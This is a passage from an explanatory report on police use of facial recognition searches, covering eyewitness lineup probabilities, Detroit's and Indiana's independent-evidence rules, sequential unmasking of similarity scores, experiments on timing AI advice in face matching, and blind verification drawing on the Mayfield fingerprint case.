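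If a search is the only reason to suspect someone, the base rate is the chance that the reviewer chose the right candidate. With the passport reviewers' error rates, that chance was at most 25% in the earlier example. A better reviewer, a sharper image or a gallery more likely to contain the offender would raise it. The table shows how much a witness's choice adds, using the ratio of about 15 from Cohen and colleagues' example and the ratio of 2.7 from the largest gallery in the student experiment.

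| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After an ordinary identification | After an identification of a close lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 23% |
| 20% | 79% | 40% |
| 35% | 89% | 59% |
| 60% | 96% | 80% |

(The two ratios come from different kinds of witness, so the table only illustrates how much the choice of ratio can matter.)

A facial recognition lead with a 35% chance of being right has the same starting chance as the average suspect in a Houston lineup, but a witness identification of that lead would be weaker evidence. On these figures, a lead would need about a 75% chance of being right before the lineup to reach the same 89% after an identification.

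### Rules that require other evidence first

In 2020, psychologists led by Gary Wells recommended that police have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. This rule, called evidence-based suspicion, is meant to keep the base rate of guilt among lineup suspects from being too low. Because a facial recognition search result is itself a kind of evidence, the rule leaves open whether one is sufficient grounds for a lineup.

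A hypothetical example shows why other evidence should come first. Suppose 20 of 100 leads are right. If police put all 100 people in lineups, and witnesses behave like the students with the largest gallery, they will identify about 11 of the guilty people and 16 of the innocent ones. Now suppose police first look for other evidence, and find it for 70% of the guilty people and 10% of the innocent ones. If only those 14 guilty and eight innocent people go into lineups, witnesses will identify about eight of the guilty and fewer than two of the innocent. Requiring other evidence first prevents most of the false identifications but also loses about three correct ones.

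Detroit adopted such a rule in its 2024 settlement with Williams. The directives attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) require a supervisor to confirm, before any photo lineup, that reliable, independent evidence other than a facial recognition lead links the suspect to the crime. Even if a witness then picks the suspect, officers may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on the lead and the identification. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

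The directives also bar police from using an image from a facial recognition search in a lineup. This ban alone would not have protected Woodruff, because police used a different photo of her, and a person who resembles the offender in one photo usually does in another. The requirement for independent evidence would probably have helped her more. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argues that only the search and the lineup seemed to connect her to the crime.

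The directives also govern how police run the lineup. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view one, which excludes a witness like the contractor in the Williams case. The person showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition. The witness must also record how confident they are.

Police could also make the lineup fairer by using other close lookalikes as fillers. In the student experiment, participants picked someone from 62.5% of the lineups in which the innocent suspect was a lookalike from the largest gallery. If they had split those choices evenly among six equally close lookalikes, each would have been picked about 10% of the time, roughly half as often as the innocent suspect actually was. But witnesses would also find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect, and under Detroit's directives, officers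 should avoid fillers who look that similar.

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) bars police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect from holding a lineup unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025). It does not define how strong the other evidence must be, so an officer might argue that a weak fact, such as the candidate living near the scene, is enough. Unlike Detroit's rules, it also does not bar an arrest based on the lead and the lineup.

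Officers also need to know about the rule. The State of Indiana's *2025 Legal Update* (2025), a summary of new laws for police, lists the other lineup requirements in detail but omits this one. It does include the requirement that a suspect's photo be recent and resemble the suspect at the time of the offence, which an eight-year-old mugshot like Woodruff's would probably fail.

Maryland requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" before police can use a search result to establish probable cause. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to make clear that a lineup held after the search does not qualify. Otherwise, police could treat the witness's choice as independent evidence, even though the search determined which suspect appeared in the lineup.

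### Why Detroit's searches fell to nine

Detroit police now rarely use facial recognition. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) gives those for 2025 up to December 28.

| Year | Searches | Leads or possible matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
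| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The department told BridgeDetroit that its stricter policy had caused the fall in searches. This is plausible because a lead is less useful if detectives must find other evidence before they can hold a lineup. However, Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that searches had already dropped from a peak of 136 in 2021. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the police chief announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued and ten months before the settlement. Bad publicity may also have discouraged officers from asking for searches.

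Fewer searches mean fewer chances to put an innocent lookalike in a lineup. The searches could have put up to 40 people in lineups in 2023 and at most one in 2025. But the counts do not show whether the remaining leads are more reliable. The share of searches that produced a lead fell from 39% in 2023 to 11% in 2025, which might mean that reviewers became more cautious. The drop might also be due to chance, since there were only nine searches in 2025. If the true rate were still 39%, nine searches would produce at most one lead about 8% of the time.

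The counts also do not show how many offenders police failed to identify because they searched less. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. It has finished auditing past cases, as the settlement required, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

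## Judging the faces before seeing scores and case details

Sequential unmasking safeguards the reviewer's choice of candidate, whereas Detroit's new rules mostly apply after that choice. The reviewer first records a judgment of the images, then sees other information in a fixed order and logs any change of mind. The method comes from DNA laboratories. There is little evidence so far that it makes people better at comparing faces, but it does leave a record of the reviewer's judgment before a score or criminal history could influence it.

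### From DNA mixtures to fingerprints

A DNA sample from a crime scene may contain traces of several people, with parts of their profiles missing. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read an ambiguous trace as fitting it. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter to a forensic science journal, proposed that analysts interpret the sample before seeing anyone's profile.

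The analyst first lists the genetic variants in the sample, estimates how many people contributed to it, and judges how likely the test is to have missed something. The analyst then writes down which variants would include or exclude a person, and looks at the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst calculates how common the remaining possible contributors' profiles are in the population before comparing the suspects' profiles with the sample. A colleague called a case manager reads the police file and keeps confessions and witness statements away from the analyst.

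Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied that nobody knew how often this bias occurred, so nobody could tell whether the new procedure had helped. Krane and colleagues answered that it would be foolish to assume DNA analysts were immune to an effect that psychologists had found in many other settings. Another commentator, Brent Ostrum, checked the studies they had cited. Several had tested only students. In two small experiments with fingerprint experts, misleading information had mostly moved the experts away from declaring a match. If facial examiners behaved the same way, hiding case details would prevent more missed matches than wrongful ones. The criminal record in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment had the opposite effect, but their participants were untrained.

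The 2008 procedure let analysts change their first interpretation as often as they liked, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased change does not prevent it. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, limits changes. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It might also require examiners to record how confident they are. They could then revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but for a confident one the laboratory would either require a blind review by a colleague or forbid the change.

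The confidence rule seems the best of these for faces. A rule that allowed additions would permit a typical mistake. A reviewer notices a mole in the candidate's photo, then looks back at the blurred still and finds a speck that might be one. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which a fingerprint examiner who made an erroneous identification had substantially changed the first analysis after seeing the other print.

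The FBI had already made a famous mistake of this kind when its examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose print a database search had returned as similar. As Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) recount in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, an official review concluded that examining the two prints side by side had probably encouraged circular reasoning. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of that review.

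### Which information should come first

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to forensic work that does not involve comparing two patterns, such as autopsies. It proposed three criteria for ordering information: relevance (how essential the information is to the task), objectivity (how little room it leaves for different interpretations) and biasing power (how strongly it could push someone towards a particular conclusion). Examiners should start with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information, and should not receive irrelevant information.

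Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet and used published experiments to rate common kinds of information from 1 to 5. They rated subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so a high number is a warning in every column:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
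| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Suspect's background, such as a criminal record | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements on a common scale, but they still suggest treating a criminal record and a computer's ranking differently. A reviewer should never see the record, because it has no bearing on whether two faces match, but should see the ranking late, because it is partly relevant.

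Reviewers should learn facts about the photos themselves early, before they see scores and case details. A reviewer can allow for a changed hairline if they know that a custody photo is eight years old, or for the angle if they know that the camera was on the ceiling.

### The steps for a candidate list

A police force could adapt the method to a facial recognition search like this:

1. The software shortens the candidate list, shuffles it and hides the scores, names and criminal records.
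2. The reviewer studies the probe image alone, rates its quality and describes the features that are visible.
3. The reviewer compares the candidates with the probe one at a time and records how strongly each face supports a match.
4. The reviewer records a conclusion, which may be that nobody matches, and a level of confidence.
5. The software reveals the ranks and scores, and the reviewer logs any change of mind with a reason.
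6. The investigator receives the first conclusion, the final one, the scores and the log.

Some fingerprint examiners have already called for laboratories to hide scores and shuffle candidate lists, according to Stewart and Kukucka. Reviewers would need to know that the order was random, or they might still favour the top face, as fingerprint examiners favoured the top print in Dror's 2012 experiment.

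Shuffling a long list could do more harm than good. In the early South Wales trial, which used lists of 200, nine in ten of the possible matches ranked in the top ten. A reviewer who looked carefully at the first 25 faces would nearly always have seen the possible match. After a shuffle, the first 25 faces would include a given candidate only 12.5% of the time. The software therefore has to shorten the list before shuffling it, and it will sometimes cut the right person.

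Viewing candidates one at a time may also have a drawback. In the experiment by Naser and colleagues, people made fewer wrong choices from target-absent lists when they saw several faces together in a grid. Comparing candidates may help people notice that several look equally like the probe, which should make them doubt any single match. A sensible compromise would be to rate each face on its own, then view them all together before recording a conclusion.

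The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest shows what the log might add. Under this procedure, Jennifer Coulson, the examiner, would have described the thief's face before seeing any candidate. She might have stopped there, because a cap and shadow hid most of the features on her checklist. If she had gone on, she would have learned at the fifth step that one algorithm had not listed Williams and that neither had returned his current licence photo. Both facts would then have reached the detective, though he might have ignored them, as he seems to have ignored the warning in capitals on the actual report.

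Many police units would struggle to provide a separate case manager. The operator who searches Britain's Police National Database also compares the faces. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research, notes that it is unclear how investigators could follow the expanded method at a crime scene, where everything is visible at once. A candidate list is easier to control because the software already determines what appears on the screen.

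### Experiments with advice shown after a first judgment

None of the experiments described here tested the full procedure on a candidate list, and such a test may not exist. The closest experiment with faces used single pairs. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people in Germany to judge 120 pairs of male faces, half of which matched. Participants judged 40 pairs without help. For another 40, they saw the software's verdict beside the photos. For the remaining 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The software judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, and participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

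People were right about 92.3% of pairs when the verdict appeared with the photos and 93.2% when they judged first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both results were better than working without help. But the timing of the verdict affected which mistakes people made. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Wrong answers | Verdict shown with the photos | Verdict shown after a first judgment |
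|---|---|---|
| Software right (3,182 judgments) | 192 (6%) | 138 (4%) |
| Software wrong (258 judgments) | 73 (28%) | 97 (38%) |
| All 3,440 judgments | 265 (7.7%) | 235 (6.8%) |

People who judged the faces first made more errors on the pairs the software got wrong than people who saw its verdict with the photos, although judging first is supposed to protect against the software's mistakes. They did better on the pairs it got right. Kokje and colleagues explain that some people's first answer matched the software's wrong one, so they never saw a contradiction. When the researchers left those cases out, people who judged first did better than those who saw the verdict with the photos. That comparison is unfair because it removes people who found a pair hard from only one group.

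On the pairs the software got wrong, 66 of the 258 first answers were already wrong, and another 31 became wrong when people changed a correct answer after seeing the software's incorrect one. The software got only nine pairs wrong in the whole experiment, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other faces.

Letting people decide when to see advice did not help overall either. In another of the team's experiments, 80 people could ask for the software's verdict after looking at a pair. They asked on 27% of pairs and tended to follow the verdict, but they were no more accurate overall than when it was always on the screen. In a further experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict and could also ask for a similarity score. They asked on only 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and often then rejected correct advice.

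Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-stakes checks such as passport control, where scepticism matters more than speed, but they do not recommend either timing for every use. Their participants seemed sceptical, keeping their own answer in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with the software. But the errors in the table do not show that this scepticism protected people when the software was wrong.

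An honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), supports the same conclusion. In it, 74 people judged pairs of photos, saw the verdict of software that was right 95% of the time, and then gave a final answer. On the pairs the software got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 78% before they saw the verdict to 64.5% after. This drop is more informative than the comparison with an earlier study, in which 74 people who saw the verdict with the photos were right 68.2% of the time on the pairs the software got wrong. The small difference between the two groups means little because they came from separate studies.

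In both experiments, people abandoned roughly one in six of their correct answers when usually accurate software wrongly contradicted them. Recording a first answer did not prevent this, but it made the changes visible. If police recorded reviewers' first and final answers and followed up the cases, they could count how often reviewers were right to switch to the software's answer. They could then decide whether to let reviewers change their conclusions.

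Changing one's mind after seeing the scores would probably do more harm with a candidate list than it did in these experiments. The software was wrong about fewer than one pair in ten, but the top-scoring face is always the wrong person when a list doesn't include the target. If most lists don't include the target, a reviewer who switches to the top-scoring face will usually be wrong.

### Details that arrive late can still sway people

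A score has some bearing on the comparison, but most case details do not. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested whether delaying irrelevant details reduces their influence. They told 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals, about a fictional man in prison for raping a colleague. Participants filled in a short scale that predicts reoffending from a man's age and criminal history, and it put him at below-average risk. They then said whether they would rate his risk higher, lower or the same.

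One group saw only the facts the scale required. A second group also read details the scale did not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim. A third group read those details after completing the scale.

| When people saw the extra details | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| From the start | 76% |
| After completing the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Delaying the details made no reliable difference, and the results were about 7.5 times more likely if delay had no effect than if it helped.

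Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop the expanded method and its worksheet, published a critical reply. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, list its three main criticisms. The method excludes irrelevant information rather than delaying it. The researchers had also told participants the correct result of the scale, which real assessors are never told. Finally, the design could not show how a person's judgment changed as new information arrived.

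Oberlader and Verschuere replied that forensic psychologists get little guidance on which information to consider, and so probably often use irrelevant details. In *Bias is persistent* they had also noted that these assessors must analyse the whole file, which makes it impossible to withhold such details completely. They had given all participants the correct result so that everyone would start from the same point. They agreed that future experiments should trace how judgments change and test other parts of the method, such as logging.

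The first criticism is the most important one for face searches, because a facial reviewer does not need to read the case file. In the experiment, withholding the details from participants was far more effective than delaying them. A candidate's criminal record should therefore go only to the investigator, and the reviewer should not see it even after recording a conclusion. The experiment provides much less evidence about delaying a similarity score, which, unlike a criminal record, is relevant to the comparison.

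Order also made little difference in another experiment, on deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* had to classify the manner of death, which is hard to determine from the autopsy alone in such cases. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the other case information, regardless of which they saw first. The researchers suggest that order matters least when the physical evidence is either very weak or very clear. If that is also true of faces, sequential unmasking may help least with blurred stills, the images reviewers most need help with.

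### When the hidden score is better than the reviewer

The main objection to hiding scores is that the algorithm may be more accurate than the reviewer. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, an algorithm still matched tiny faces reliably when people did no better than chance. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a top score just above 0.85 had a likelihood ratio of about 28. Kokje and colleagues warn that when an algorithm is much better than people, ignoring its correct advice is a bigger problem than following its mistakes.

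Defenders of sequential unmasking can reply that it only delays the score. The investigator ends up with both the score and an opinion that the score did not influence. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being the right person, and that a reviewer accepts 75% of right candidates and 25% of wrong ones. The reviewer's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a rejection has a ratio of one third. The table shows the candidate's chance of being the right person if the score has a ratio of 28 and the two judgments are independent:

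| What the reviewer did | Chance that the candidate is right |
|---|---|
| Accepted before seeing the score | 90% |
| Said "match" only because of the score | 76% |
| Rejected before seeing the score | 51% |

An investigator who receives only the word "match" and a high score cannot tell the first case from the second. The third case is also worth knowing about, because a candidate with an even chance of being the thief deserves a closer look even though the reviewer said no. (A score and a reviewer both respond to likeness, so they are not fully independent, and the true chance after an acceptance would be somewhat lower than 90%.)

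The reply is weaker if reviewers have the final say after seeing the score. People in the 2026 experiment kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the software correctly contradicted them. A police force could instead prevent reviewers from changing their conclusions and use a tested formula to combine each conclusion with the score.

Police can also use a score without showing it to the reviewer. If the probe is sharp and the best score is as low as 0.72, the laboratory's figures suggest that the person is almost certainly not in the gallery. The software could discard that list of lookalikes before a reviewer saw it. But reviewers who knew about this filter might assume that the remaining lists usually contained the person sought, and judge the faces less strictly.

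### Who should allow for the prior

It is harder to decide when an examiner should see the prior probability than when they should see a score or a criminal record. Dror and colleagues list expectations from past cases as a source of bias. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of such expectations at 4, but only 1 or 2 if past results were fairly evenly split, such as 60% to 40%. They rate the irrelevance of these expectations at a middling 3, which reflects disagreement about whether an examiner should use the prior at all.

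On one view, the examiner should report only the strength of the facial evidence. The investigator or the court can then combine it with the prior and the rest of the case.

The opposing view is that context makes decisions more accurate. A reviewer who knows that a candidate was in prison on the day of the theft can drop that candidate and look harder at the others. A fact hidden from the reviewer may go unused, because the investigator may never look for it, as happened with the whereabouts of Angela Lipps and Jalil Richardson. Classifying a death, for example, needs context, since a gunshot wound alone may not show whether the person committed suicide.

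The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is how strongly two faces support a match, and the other is whether police should spend time on the candidate. The candidate's address is relevant only to the second. A reviewer who picks somebody from a list answers both at once, by deciding that the likeness is strong enough to act on. How strong it needs to be depends on how often such candidates turn out to be the right person.

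A force could separate the two questions by having reviewers rate how alike each pair of faces is, then setting a rule for which ratings become leads. The rule would be stricter for long lists and for galleries that seldom contain the offender. Reviewers would not have to guess the base rate, but they would still have expectations from past cases, which software cannot remove.

Separating the tasks can also leave a gap. In the earlier example of 40 right candidates among 1,000, the prior odds were 1 to 24 and the reviewer's acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 20. The investigator's estimate depends on who allows for the prior:

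| Who allows for the prior | Estimated chance that the candidate is right |
|---|---|
| Neither the reviewer nor the investigator | 95% |
| One of them | 45% |
| Both of them | 3% |

In the first row, a blinded reviewer correctly reports strong facial evidence, and the investigator mistakes the strength of that evidence for the probability that the match is right. Each may believe that the other has accounted for the prior. In the last row, the investigator makes the opposite mistake by discounting a figure that the reviewer has already reduced, and drops a lead that had almost an even chance of being right.

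On each lead report, a force could give investigators its own past results as counts, such as "Of 200 past leads with this rating and similar image quality, 70 were the right person." This figure already reflects the reviewers' skill and the rarity of true matches, so the investigator should not reduce it again because matches are rare. The investigator could still adjust it for other evidence, such as an alibi or a phone record.

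Few forces have the follow-up records needed to calculate that figure. A force without them could at least state on each report that the reviewer has not accounted for how rarely a search finds the right person, and that the investigator must do so.

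## Blind verification by a second reviewer

Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert concluded that a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. All four were wrong, and the last three knew when they examined the print that someone had already declared a match.

In blind verification, a second reviewer makes the comparison without knowing the first reviewer's conclusion. This prevents the second reviewer from agreeing out of respect for a colleague or because they expect a match. But a strong resemblance can fool both reviewers even when they work independently, which is a serious problem when software has picked the candidates for their resemblance.

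### How four experts agreed on the wrong man

Spanish police found the print on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. An FBI computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, according to a 2006 review by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Mayfield's print ranked fourth. The print on the bag came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian who was not in the database, so the list was target-absent.

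The first examiner made his mistake because the two fingerprints looked alike, not because he knew details of the case. Ten of the points where ridges end or split formed nearly the same pattern on Mayfield's finger as on Daoud's. The candidate list showed no names, and according to the inspector general's office, the examiner knew only an identification number and which finger he was looking at.

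FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification, and the verifier knew what the first had decided. In the Mayfield case, the verifier was a respected retired examiner working on contract. He does not seem to have rushed, since he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. He declined to be interviewed, and the FBI had not required him to write down his reasoning. The unit chief, who also reviewed the match, admitted that his regard for the first two examiners had biased him.

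The inspector general's office did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, mainly because the court's expert had reached the same conclusion without any pressure from FBI colleagues. His agreement is good evidence against deference as the cause, but weaker evidence against expectation, because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification and he knew the answer he was checking. Only a blind examiner could have shown whether the print was convincing by itself.

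The unit chief also said that he had not had to resolve any disputes between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This high rate of agreement could mean that the first examiners were very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that the verifiers nearly always went along with them.

The inspector general's office recommended slipping non-matching decoy prints into a small share of all verifications, so verifiers could never assume that a colleague had found a match. The FBI found suitable decoys slow to produce and instead began blind verification in cases where an examiner had reached a conclusion about only one print, even if that conclusion was "not a match" or "inconclusive". A supervisor chooses the blind verifier from another team and provides an unmarked photograph. Examiners later said they could not guess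 what the first examiner had concluded.

### Fingerprint examiners who work separately

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) is the best-known evidence for blind verification, although its test did not include any verification. A team led by Bradford Ulery gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of a database of 58 million people. Examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.1%.

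No two examiners made the same false match. In five of the six cases, a large majority of the other examiners who saw the pair correctly said the prints came from different fingers, and in the sixth, most were undecided. A blind second examiner would therefore probably have caught all six errors. About 23 people judged each pair on average, so this conclusion rests on many more than six second opinions.

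Blind verification would have been less effective against missed matches. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded 0.56% of those pairs (7.5% of 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because some pairs misled more examiners than others.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that examiners retested months later repeated about 30% of their own false exclusions, and estimates that a different examiner would have repeated only 19%. A second examiner helps partly because a few error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the mistakes, and a colleague chosen at random is likely to be more accurate than they are.

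The pattern held in a newer test with a larger database, which should produce closer lookalikes. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.2% of non-matching pairs. One person made most of these errors, and no two examiners made the same one, but other examiners repeated 15% of the false exclusions.

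We can infer little from these results about how often two facial reviewers would make the same mistake. A fingerprint examiner in the 2025 test was about 300 times as likely to declare a match for a matching pair as for a non-matching one. In earlier experiments with untrained people comparing difficult faces, that ratio was often only 2 to 4. Two people who each accept a fifth or a third of lookalikes will often make the same false match by chance, whereas this would hardly ever happen if each made a false match only once in several hundred comparisons.

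### Verifiers who know the first answer

The clearest evidence that knowing the first answer increases agreement comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* reports that the odds of disagreement about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second examiner worked blind. For example, if examiners who knew the first answer disagreed with it 10% of the time, blind examiners would disagree about 36% of the time.

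Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. They also point out that the study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so when blind examiners disagreed more often, they might have been catching mistakes or wrongly rejecting some sound conclusions.

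Scurich and Albright call verification by someone who knows the first answer "worse than ineffective", because a court may believe that two people independently reached the same conclusion. They cite a 2023 test in which an examiner made a false match and a colleague who knew the examiner's answer confirmed it.

Fingerprint studies provide weaker evidence against non-blind verification. In one small trial, verifiers caught all nine false matches they received, but none of the false exclusions. In another experiment, fingerprint experts who had heard a famous colleague's conclusion became more reluctant to give a definite answer, while untrained people tended to follow it. A verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion can evidently still catch some false matches, so non-blind verification has some value, though it deserves much less weight than blind verification.

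*Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, a police study by Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, measured fingerprint examiners' performance with and without biasing information. The National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* reports no false matches and 3% missed matches after independent reviewers had checked the examiners' decisions.

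The closest evidence on faces is Howard and colleagues' booklet experiment. It suggests that a verifier who knew the first reviewer's answer might accept about six more lookalikes in every 100 than a blind verifier would. However, the participants were untrained, and no earlier reviewer had actually chosen the pairs.

### When two reviewers see the same lookalike

Suppose two blind reviewers each accept 70% of right candidates and 30% of lookalikes. If their decisions are independent, both will accept 49% of right candidates (70% of 70%) and 9% of lookalikes (30% of 30%). Compared with using one reviewer, requiring both to accept removes most false matches but also loses 21 more of every 100 right candidates.

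The 9% is too low if some lookalikes are more convincing than others. Suppose half of them fool 50% of reviewers and the other half fool 10%. Each reviewer still accepts 30% on average, but both accept 25% of the convincing half and 1% of the rest, or 13% overall. In general:

share of lookalikes that both accept = m² + v

Here m is the average share of reviewers that a lookalike fools, and v is the variance of that share across lookalikes. In this example, m² is 9% and v is 4%.

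The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates, of whom 200 are the person sought:

| Who must accept the candidate | Right candidates accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Share of accepted candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 98 | 72 | 58% |
| Two reviewers, some shared errors | 98 | 104 | 49% |

(Right candidates also vary in how easy they are to recognise, so two reviewers would probably agree on somewhat more than 98 of them.)

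The errors overlap because the first reviewer has already filtered the lookalikes, and five in six of those accepted come from the convincing half. The second reviewer therefore faces a harder set than the first did and accepts 43% of it, even without knowing the first decision.

A candidate list makes both reviewers more likely to make the same mistake, since the software has already searched a whole gallery for the most convincing faces. Both reviewers also work from the same still. If a cap hides the thief's hairline, neither can notice that the candidate's hairline is different. In the extreme case, where 30% of lookalikes fool everyone and the rest fool nobody, the second reviewer catches none of the first reviewer's false matches.

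The 2023 firearms test shows how badly an average error rate can mislead. Examiners usually make false matches on no more than 1% of items in that series of tests, which suggests that two blind examiners would both be wrong about once in 10,000 comparisons. But that year's test included three bullets from a gun that left confusingly similar marks, and the false-match rate for them was about 19%. Two blind examiners would both have accepted such a bullet almost 4% of the time. (The marks varied between test kits, so the figure for a particular bullet could be higher or lower.)

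A second reviewer who receives only the probe and the chosen candidate can guess that a colleague chose that face. It is better to send the whole list in a new random order and count the reviewers as agreeing only if they pick the same person.

The passport officers' error rates give a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose two such reviewers work separately on lists of eight in the earlier example of 1,000 searches. They would both pick the offender about 63 times, compared with about 130 times for one reviewer. If the wrong faces were all equally convincing, they would agree on the same wrong person from about 25 of the 730 target-absent lists, and about 72% of their agreed choices would be right. If one face on each of those lists attracted 60% of the wrong choices, they would agree on a wrong person about 76 times, and only 45% would be right. (These figures leave out wrong choices from lists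 that included the offender.)

Either result is much better than the 25% for one reviewer, but the police would lose half of the right choices. A force could limit the loss by asking a third person to settle disagreements. With the rates in the earlier single-candidate example, a majority of three would accept 78% of right candidates. It would also accept 22% of lookalikes if errors were independent and 26% if half of the lookalikes were more convincing, which is little better than the 30% for a single reviewer.

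Discussion is a riskier way to settle a disagreement. The inspector general's office warned that a dissenting verifier might be "talked into" agreement, and suggested that new examiners start over. Another option is to give the investigator both answers. A lead that one reviewer accepted and another rejected may still justify a phone call, but should not be presented as a confirmed match.

### Pooling separate judgments of faces

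Experiments on faces have mostly tested whether several opinions are better than one, rather than whether a second person catches the first one's mistakes. In 2013, David White and other psychologists averaged the answers of people who had independently judged the same pairs of faces, and found that the averages became more accurate as the groups grew. Averaging cancels out one person's odd reaction to a face, but not an error that most of the group shares.

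In 2015, Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton found that pairs who worked together matched faces more accurately than individuals, mainly because the weaker member of each pair improved. A 2018 experiment led by Géraldine Jeckeln found that discussing answers and simply averaging them improved accuracy by similar amounts. This suggests that a police unit would lose little accuracy by keeping its reviewers apart, and their separate answers would show where they disagreed.

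The strongest results for professionals come from the 2018 comparison in which examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers all outperformed students. Jonathon Phillips of NIST and his colleagues asked 184 people to rate 20 difficult pairs of faces from −3 (sure the faces belonged to different people) to +3 (sure they belonged to the same person). Each participant's score was the chance that they would rate a random matching pair higher than a random mismatched one. Guessing would give a score of about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

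| Who made the judgments | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Student | 0.68 |
| Facial reviewer | 0.87 |
| Facial examiner | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |
| Four facial examiners, averaged | 1.00 |
| One facial examiner and the best algorithm, averaged | 1.00 |

Combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. That makes sense if a second examiner is more likely than an algorithm to repeat the first examiner's mistakes. Combining judgments did not help much when one of them was poor.

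A team with a perfect score on this test could still make errors in casework. With 12 matching and eight mismatched pairs, the score depends on only 96 comparisons between ratings, and an examiner's 0.93 means that about seven of them came out in the wrong order. The score also measures only the order of the ratings, so a team could rank every pair correctly and still set its dividing line between matches and mismatches in the wrong place.

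These experiments suggest that blind verification would help, because the researchers averaged ratings from people who had not seen each other's answers. But they did not test it directly, since nobody passed a chosen candidate to a second person, and averaging is a different rule from requiring agreement. If one reviewer rates a candidate +1 and another −3, the average is −1, a fairly clear rejection. Two hesitant ratings of +1 would count as agreement under a yes-or-no rule, although neither reviewer was sure. A force that used blind verification would therefore do better to collect ratings than yes-or-no verdicts.

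The result for the examiner and the algorithm should be applied carefully to a police search. In Phillips's test, the researchers chose the pairs, so the algorithm's scores added new information. On a candidate list, the algorithm has already picked every face, so treating its high score as an independent check partly repeats the search. A different algorithm might provide a more useful check if it can handle the image.

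### What the rules require

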